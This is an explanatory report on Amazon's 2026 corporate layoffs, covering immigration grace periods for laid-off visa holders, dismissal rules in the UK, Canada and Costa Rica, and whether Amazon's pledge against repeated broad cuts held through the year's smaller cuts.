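The H-1B, the best-known of these visas, lets an employer hire a skilled foreign worker for a particular job, and the worker's legal status depends on that job. Until January 2017, people who lost the job were immediately in violation of their status. *Guide to Terminated Noncitizen Workers* (Mehta, 2022) gives the example of someone dismissed on a Friday who flies home that Sunday. That person would have had to disclose the violation on every later visa application.

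Since then, a federal rule has allowed a grace period of up to 60 days. The rule also covers workers' dependants and several other work visas, including the L-1, which companies use to transfer staff from offices abroad. If the person's permission to stay expires before the 60 days are up, the grace period ends on that date, according to Fragomen's *United States* (2026), an alert from an immigration law firm.

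The grace period doesn't include a right to work. Shen (2026) explains in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* that a new employer can file a petition during the 60 days, and that an H-1B worker may be able to start the new job as soon as the petition is filed. The worker doesn't have to go through the annual H-1B lottery again. Someone who can't find a job in time can apply for student or visitor status, which may allow a longer stay but not ordinary employment.

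L-1 holders have fewer options. Their visa depends on earlier work for a related company abroad, so a new employer usually can't take it over. The new employer might have to enter them in the H-1B lottery instead, unless they have been through it before.

Losing a job can also set back an application for permanent residence. If the government had already approved Amazon's immigrant petition for an employee, the employee could generally keep their place in the queue, but a new employer would have to repeat much of the paperwork. According to Mehta, however, people whose final application has been pending for at least 180 days can move to a similar job without starting again.

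### When did the 60 days start?

Amazon's paid notice period made it hard to tell when the 60-day grace period for laid-off visa holders began, because staff stopped working three months before their employment ended. Other companies had used similar arrangements in earlier layoffs, and Above the Law's *USCIS Explains Solution to 60-Day Grace Period for Laid-Off Immigrant Workers* (2023) describes widespread confusion about whether the grace period started on the last day of work or the last day of pay.

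In March 2023, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides visa petitions, clarified when the grace period of up to 60 days begins. It starts the day after employment ends, and USCIS typically determines that end date from "the last day for which a salary or wage is paid" (quoted in Reiff, 2023, *USCIS Clarifies Start Date for Maximum 60-Day Grace Period*).

The table shows how that guidance applies to the January layoffs. It also shows a more cautious reading, in which employment ended when Amazon released people from work.

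| | Employment ends with pay | Employment ends at notification |
|---|---|---|
| Last day of employment | 28 April | 28 January |
| First day of grace period | 29 April | 29 January |
| Last day of grace period | 27 June | 29 March |
| Days after notification | 150 | 60 |

If the last day of pay was 27 April, the first deadline was a day earlier, on 26 June. Anyone in Washington with a separation date of 30 June would have had until 29 August.

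Severance probably didn't give visa holders more time, even if it equalled several months' salary, because Amazon offered it for leaving and not as wages for continued employment. A visa holder who moved to another role at Amazon before the separation date would not have needed the grace period, so an internal transfer mattered more to them than to most of their colleagues.

#### Was the later deadline safe?

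The later deadline was the more likely one, but it wasn't certain. In 2022, Mehta advised treating the day an employee stops working as the end of employment, even if the employer keeps paying. He relied on two older documents:

- In a 1999 opinion, an immigration official wrote that 60 days of normal pay and benefits, offered as severance, did not preserve the status of workers whose employment had ended. The official distinguished them from workers who were on leave.
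- In a June 2020 memo, USCIS told its officers that they could question a period without work if it was longer than "a reasonable transition between assignments".

Amazon's staff look more like the workers on leave in the 1999 opinion, since Amazon told them their employment would continue through the notice period. The 2020 memo is a bigger problem for them, because 90 days with no next assignment is hard to call a transition. Mehta wrote four months before USCIS published its guidance on the last day of pay, which weakens his case for the earlier date. But USCIS wrote "typically", and the guidance, as Reiff quotes it, covers when the grace period starts. It doesn't directly settle whether three months without work could itself break the conditions of a visa.

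A petition filed by a new employer on 15 May would be six weeks before the deadline under one reading and almost seven weeks after it under the other. Visa holders could avoid this risk only by having a petition filed by 29 March, while Amazon was still paying them.

The government can also shorten or refuse the grace period. It rarely did so in the past, but refusals had become more common by September 2026, according to Fragomen. Another law firm, Fredrikson, says a worker can face deportation proceedings even when the new employer files on time. A company that lays off an H-1B worker has to withdraw its petition to end its obligation to pay wages, and immigration lawyers have reported that the withdrawal sometimes leads the government to issue a Notice to Appear, the first step in those proceedings. Judges often dismiss these cases, but the worker may have to put travel and career plans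 on hold in the meantime. Amazon had little reason to withdraw petitions before 28 April, because it had promised to pay people until then.

#### Are there any known cases from Amazon?

There seem to be no documented cases or reliable figures for visa holders in the January round. State layoff notices don't record immigration status. PPC Land's *Amazon layoffs spark H-1B visa controversy as employees allege bias* describes an argument on an anonymous forum, where some participants wanted a law requiring companies to lay off non-residents before US citizens, and others objected to treating the layoffs as an immigration issue. The article doesn't show whether Amazon's visa workers were more or less likely than their colleagues to lose their jobs.

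People laid off in any future round may face harsher rules. On 11 September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed abolishing the grace period, partly to reduce its own workload. Affected workers would have to leave as soon as their employment ended unless they had another right to stay, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration proposes ending H-1B grace period after job loss* (2026). Shen, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that the change would create more paperwork, since many people would first have to apply for visitor status and then change back. The proposal came too late to affect the January round, because even those who left Amazon at the end of June had already reached their sixtieth day. Without a grace period, a paid notice period like Amazon's could be the only time a visa holder had to find another job.

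### Which other countries lost jobs?

The evidence of job cuts outside the United States is strongest for Canada and Costa Rica. Both were mentioned with the United States in the email that AWS staff received by mistake on 27 January, and Amazon later confirmed cuts in both.

According to CRN, AWS executives wrote that they had finished notifying affected staff in Canada. Share Lawyers' *Amazon’s Latest Layoffs Signal Ongoing Tech Job Uncertainty for Canada* calls the number of Canadian layoffs unclear, and Amazon declined to give one. Decoder.ca's *Amazon Layoffs Spark Concern in Vancouver* (2026) puts Amazon's corporate staff in downtown Vancouver at roughly 4,500. At the worldwide layoff rate of 4.6%, about 200 of them would have lost their jobs, but there is no evidence that the cuts were spread evenly.

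Amazon confirmed the Costa Rican job cuts but gave no figure, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Faces Job Losses as Amazon Slashes Thousands in Global Overhaul* (2026). It employed close to 15,000 people there, and the cuts reportedly affected technology, human resources and retail support, including some supervisors. Three weeks earlier, the government had agreed to Amazon's request to lower the number of jobs it must maintain under its free trade zone agreement. Q Costa Rica's *Amazon lowers job target in Costa Rica from 16,000 to 8,000* (2026) attributes the request to changes in the company's global model. The new minimum allowed Amazon to employ fewer people in the country, but it isn't a forecast of how many would lose their jobs.

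For the United Kingdom, Retail Gazette's *Job cuts show Amazon ‘cannot be trusted’, says union* (2026) reported that the cuts would affect corporate roles and were "believed to be in the hundreds", without identifying the source of that estimate. Amazon had about 75,000 UK employees, but its corporate offices are in London and Manchester, so the total doesn't help much in judging how heavy the cuts were.

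The usual estimate for job losses in India is 500 to 700. Storyboard18's *Amazon global layoffs likely to affect 500-700 jobs in India* attributes it to unnamed sources who spoke to Business Standard, while People Matters, a human resources magazine, attributes the same range to unnamed sources cited by Inc42, a business news site. The second report makes the range more credible, though both outlets could have spoken to the same people. An email to Amazon's staff in India didn't settle the number. The Free Press Journal's *Amazon Confirms 16,000 Job Cuts Starting Today* (2026) says thousands of people in India were expected to lose their jobs but gives no source. People Matters also mentions a report of up to 1,500 Indian job losses, but that report dates from November 2025 and concerns earlier cuts.

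Business Standard's sources also said disappointing results from the last two or three sales events in India may have contributed to the cuts there, a reason Galetti had not given. If they were right, some of the Indian job losses had more to do with weak sales than with layers of management.

Sky News' *Amazon to cut 16,000 jobs globally to streamline operations* (2026) reported that the vast majority of the cuts would be in the Americas, again without naming a source. The other estimates fit that. If "hundreds" in the UK means between 200 and 900, Britain and India together lost 700 to 1,600 jobs, or 4% to 10% of the round. Roughly 12,600 jobs don't appear in the US state filings, so at least 11,000 of those would have been outside Britain and India. Most of those were probably in the United States, Canada and Costa Rica, but the sources don't show how many were in each country.

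### Why did the timing vary between countries?

Amazon (2026) told staff in its January message that timing would "vary internationally based on local and country level requirements". In the AWS memo, executives wrote that local processes outside the United States and Canada might include "time for consultation with employee representatives", so some people could wait longer to learn whether they were affected.

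#### The United Kingdom

In the UK, for example, an employer must consult workforce representatives if it proposes to make 20 or more people redundant at one workplace within 90 days. The first dismissals can't take effect until 30 days after consultation begins, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more redundancies. The two sides must discuss ways to avoid the redundancies, reduce their number or soften their effects.

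If Amazon had proposed at least 100 redundancies in London and started consulting on 28 January, the first could have taken effect on 14 March. That is more than six weeks before the first American separation date, so consultation doesn't necessarily keep people on the payroll longer than Amazon's 90 days. The bigger difference is that Amazon could email American employees to say it was eliminating their roles, while in a British collective redundancy the cuts should still be a proposal when consultation starts. The number may change before consultation ends, so the "hundreds" of UK jobs cited in January may differ from the number of people who eventually left.

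There seems to be no public account of how Amazon's UK consultation went. The GMB, a large British union, condemned the cuts and said Amazon could not be trusted, but did not mention consultation in its published comments.

UK law also guarantees redundancy pay to employees with at least two years' service, but it caps the weekly pay used in the calculation, so the amounts are low for well-paid office staff. A 35-year-old engineer with five years at Amazon would have been entitled to less than £4,000, in addition to notice pay. Amazon may have offered more, but its UK terms are not public.

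#### Canada

Amazon notified AWS staff in Canada on the American timetable, but the law on dismissal is different there, and most Canadian employees come under provincial rules. British Columbia, for example, requires 8 to 16 weeks' notice when an employer dismisses 50 or more people at one location within two months. If Amazon had dismissed 200 people in Vancouver, the minimum would have been 12 weeks, or 84 days, which is close to what it gave its American staff.

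Canadian courts can also award much more than the provincial minimum. An employee dismissed without cause is entitled to reasonable notice or pay in its place, unless a valid contract limits that right. The amount depends on factors such as age, length of service and the kind of job. Samfiru Tumarkin, a law firm looking for clients, advertises that eligible employees can receive up to 24 months' compensation. That is the top of the range, so most people in the January round could expect far less. Still, a Canadian employee who thought Amazon's offer was too low had a basis for negotiating that most Americans lacked.

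#### Costa Rica

The process in Costa Rica was much closer to the American one. The Tico Times reports that notices began arriving at about 5 a.m. on 28 January, that supervisors told some people in short meetings, and that one worker lost access to company systems soon afterwards. Others said they had learned of their dismissal from emails the day before, possibly the message AWS sent too early.

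Amazon let these employees apply for other roles, but sources told reporters that few were available. Those who didn't find one would get severance based on their years of service and keep their benefits for a set period. Costa Rican law requires severance when an employer dismisses someone without cause, so Amazon may have been legally obliged to pay part of it. It is unclear whether Amazon paid more than the legal minimum, or whether anyone there had as long as 90 days to look for another role.

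## Did Amazon keep to "not our plan"?

Amazon did not announce another company-wide round of corporate layoffs between 28 January and early December 2026, so Galetti's statement held in the sense she most likely meant. But Amazon made at least six smaller cuts in those ten months, with no more than about 11 weeks between known cuts.

### What did Galetti rule out?

In the January message that Amazon published, Galetti wrote that some staff might ask whether the layoffs were the start of "a new rhythm", with broad reductions every few months. She answered, "That's not our plan." She added that every team would keep reviewing how it worked and "make adjustments as appropriate", as Amazon always had.

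Her denial was fairly narrow. Amazon could cut 200 jobs in a different unit every month, or another 16,000 after a gap of a year or more, without contradicting her. She was also describing a plan, which Amazon could change, and she did not say how long it would apply.

The "adjustments" she mentioned could probably include job cuts. She didn't say so explicitly, but she used the sentence to qualify an answer about layoffs.

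Journalists read the passage in opposite ways. The full headline of CRN Asia's *Amazon confirms 16,000 layoffs to remove 'bureaucracy'* added that Amazon had "no plans for more cuts ahead", a much stronger claim than Galetti made. Five weeks later, Bensinger (2026) wrote in *Amazon cuts more jobs; this time in robotics unit* that Amazon had hinted in January that layoffs would continue. Bensinger's reading is closer to the text. Anyone who had seen only the CRN Asia headline would have thought Amazon broke a promise when it cut the robotics jobs.

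Galetti was right that smaller cuts were not new. Over the two years before the October round, Amazon had made piecemeal cuts in books, devices and its Wondery podcast business, according to a Reuters report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Fortune also mentions small cuts at AWS in 2025. So even a return to normal would have meant some layoffs every year.

### Was the January round already planned in October?

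Amazon also published Galetti's October forecast that the company would find more layers to remove in 2026. The forecast seems to describe gradual trimming rather than 16,000 job cuts in the first month of the year. It was also easy to miss, since a report carried by Fortune (2025) the same day said Amazon had not indicated whether more job cuts would follow.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources said managers could choose when to cut jobs. If that is right, Amazon knew in October that some teams had put off their cuts, and the January round was the second half of a single reduction.

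This partly supports Galetti. If the second round was only a delayed part of the first, there was less reason to expect a third, even though two large rounds three months apart looked like the start of a series. Her explanation that some teams had finished late also implies they had finished by January.

It also gave staff a reason to be wary of her. In October she had made only a general remark about 2026, while some managers were reportedly holding back cuts. An employee who remembered that might reasonably have wondered what she had left out of the January message. In January she neither repeated nor withdrew her October forecast, which covered all of 2026.

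### What did Amazon cut after January?

The table lists the corporate cuts that reporters have identified since the January round. Amazon did not publish a number for any of them.

| Date in 2026 | Unit | Jobs cut | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Robotics | At least 100 | Two unnamed people |
| Mid-May | Selling Partner Services | Unknown | None |
| 22 July (confirmed) | Artificial general intelligence | Unknown | None |
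| 7 October (confirmed) | Mostly Stores | Fewer than 1,000 | One unnamed person |
| 28 October | Devices and services | No more than 250 | One unnamed person |
| 1 December | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business and HR | Fewer than 1,000 | One unnamed person |

#### March to July

The robotics unit designs machines mainly for Amazon's warehouses. Amazon told Bensinger that it regularly reviews its organisations to make sure teams are "best set up to innovate and deliver for our customers". In January, Amazon had stopped developing Blue Jay, a multi-armed robot it had unveiled only three months earlier. That may have made some of the jobs unnecessary, though Amazon did not give it as the reason. Scott Dresser, the vice president in charge of robotics, called the cuts "difficult but necessary" in a memo quoted in TechRepublic's *Robots Rise, Humans Fall*, and said the unit remained a critical investment.

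In April, a rumour spread that Amazon would make a third large round of cuts in May. People Matters' *Amazon to cut 14,000 jobs across AWS, retail and HR* attributed it to another publication, Asia Business Outlook, and noted that Amazon had not confirmed it. The October round was also 14,000 jobs, so the rumour may have been a garbled account of those earlier cuts.

In May, Amazon confirmed a much smaller round of job cuts in Selling Partner Services, which helps outside merchants set up and run their accounts on Amazon's marketplace. Outlook Business quotes a spokesperson as saying that Amazon had decided after a review to eliminate "a relatively small number of roles" there. Vimal (2026) also asked Amazon about the cuts but did not get an exact figure.

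The July cut was in the organisation working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could learn and apply knowledge as broadly as a person. Amazon gave a more specific explanation this time, telling Millward (2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*) that large AI models were still among its most important projects, but that it was "sharpening our focus" on the work that mattered most to customers. David Luan, who had led Amazon's AGI Lab, had left in the preceding months.

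#### October to December

Amazon confirmed on 7 October that it had cut jobs, mostly in Stores, the division that runs its main shopping website. Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that staff in the United States, India and the UK lost their jobs. Bishop's *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (2026) lists customer service, seller support and retail engineering among the teams affected. Amazon confirmed the cuts during Prime Big Deal Days, one of its largest sales events of the year.

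The reported size of this cut grew as outlets retold it. Reuters' source had said "fewer than 1,000", which is only an upper limit. *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026) changed that to "nearly 1,000", and three weeks later Reuters itself wrote "about 1,000". Bishop's "hundreds" is the safer description.

On 28 October, exactly a year after it announced the October 2025 round, Amazon cut up to 250 jobs in devices and services, mainly in software development. It had just released new Kindle e-readers and tablets. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cuts more jobs, in devices unit, after flurry of product rollouts* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that Amazon sent text messages and emails early that morning, as it had in the large rounds. In one email, an HR vice president wrote that the cuts followed "a thorough review of our structure". Galetti had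 used almost the same phrase in her January email to laid-off staff.

The 1 December cut affected the widest range of teams. Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026) lists books, Kindle, Amazon Business (which sells to companies) and HR. The cut came during re:Invent, AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas. Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser told KIRO 7 that the company was "always looking at our team structures" and that the new structure would help it deliver on its priorities (*Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees*, 2026).

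Here too, the real number of cuts is probably well below 1,000. GeekWire put it at a few hundred, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026). On 4 December, *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (James, 2026) reported about 300 cuts across the stores team and elsewhere.

#### Is the list complete?

Amazon probably did not keep to "not our plan". On 2 November, it filed a WARN notice in Washington for 95 people, some of them remote, with separation dates from 7 December to 25 January 2027. KIRO 7 reports that they had all received at least 90 days' notice, and that Amazon described the layoffs as part of cuts it had already announced.

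Anyone leaving on 7 December must therefore have heard by 8 September, a month before the Stores cut. They may have lost their jobs in the July cut or an earlier one, with unusually long warning. Otherwise, Amazon made another cut in late summer that is missing from the table. People leaving in late January could have heard as late as 27 October, so the notice may combine several small cuts.

### Did people get 90 paid days again?

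Amazon told Millward that US staff laid off from the AGI organisation would receive 90 days of pay and benefits, help finding work elsewhere and temporary health benefits, and could qualify for severance. These are essentially the January terms. The Washington notice also gives at least 90 days, but doesn't specify whether people had to work during that time.

It is unclear how long people affected by the other cuts stayed on the payroll. According to TechRepublic, the robotics staff were due to get severance, health insurance and job placement support, and Vimal lists much the same for Selling Partner Services. In December, people who did not move to another job at Amazon could qualify for a similar package, with terms that varied by location. None of these accounts mentions 90 days. Reporters may have left it out, since Amazon would have had little reason to treat robotics engineers worse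 than AGI researchers.

But Amazon was freer to offer less in a small cut, which might not trigger any of the notice laws.

### Did the statement hold?

Judging by the numbers, Amazon has mostly kept to "not our plan". If the robotics cut was close to the reported minimum of 100, the four cuts with known limits total at most about 2,350 jobs, or 15% of the January round. Even a cut of 1,000 jobs would be about 0.3% of a corporate workforce of 350,000, compared with 4.6% in January.

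There are no figures for the May and July cuts, but they are unlikely to change the comparison much, because together they would have to exceed 13,000 jobs to bring the total up to January's. Amazon called the May cut "relatively small", and the July one affected parts of a single organisation. Reuters described the October cut as the latest in "a series of small reductions" since the two large rounds.

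Amazon's explanations of the later cuts are also consistent with routine adjustments. It used nearly the same sentence about structure and priorities on 7 October and 1 December. On 28 October, it said the devices cuts would help it "operate more efficiently" and fit its product roadmap. It had said almost the same about an earlier cut of fewer than 100 jobs in its books organisation, according to Publishers Weekly. In its statements about the 2026 cuts, Amazon does not mention removing layers, which was Galetti's reason for the large rounds. So these cuts look more like the ones Amazon was making before her campaign against bureaucracy than a continuation of it.

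The three cuts Amazon made in the eight weeks from 7 October came to fewer than 2,250 jobs in total, and there is no sign that Amazon planned them as one programme. Calling them a "broad" reduction would stretch the word a long way, since Galetti was writing about cuts of 14,000 and 16,000 jobs. One could still argue that the December cut was broad because it affected several businesses as well as HR, and the three cuts together covered a large part of Amazon's consumer business.

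The case against Amazon is stronger if the question is whether staff could stop worrying. Some units were hit again and again:

- Seller support lost jobs in May and again in October.
- HR lost jobs in both large rounds and again in December. Before the first of them, Fortune had reported plans to cut as much as 15% of HR staff.
- Devices, which Reuters had named among the units affected in January, lost more jobs in October.

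Employees in these teams who kept their jobs in January were still at risk. The later, smaller cuts also came with less public warning. News of the January round leaked six days ahead, and Galetti published a message to the whole company. Amazon confirmed the later cuts only in short statements to reporters, in several cases after employees had already told the press. An engineer in devices might have had no warning before a morning text message.

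There is little evidence of how employees felt about this. Some of those affected in October contacted Reuters and shared posts from internal Slack channels, but the posts that Deccan Chronicle describes are about which teams lost people, not whether Galetti had kept her word. At least some trade publications seem to have found the April rumour of another 14,000 job cuts believable, less than three months after she wrote that broad cuts every few months were not the plan.

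Staff faced less risk than before, since the later cuts with known limits on their size took fewer than one corporate job in 100. But employees still had no good way of knowing whether their own team would be next, and Galetti had not promised them one. "Small cuts every couple of months, wherever a team decides it needs them" would have been a fair forecast of 2026 and is compatible with everything she wrote, though it would have been much less reassuring.

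It is too early to say whether Amazon will continue to keep to its plan. Its last two waves of layoffs each began in autumn, with the largest announcement coming the following January, in 2023 and 2026.
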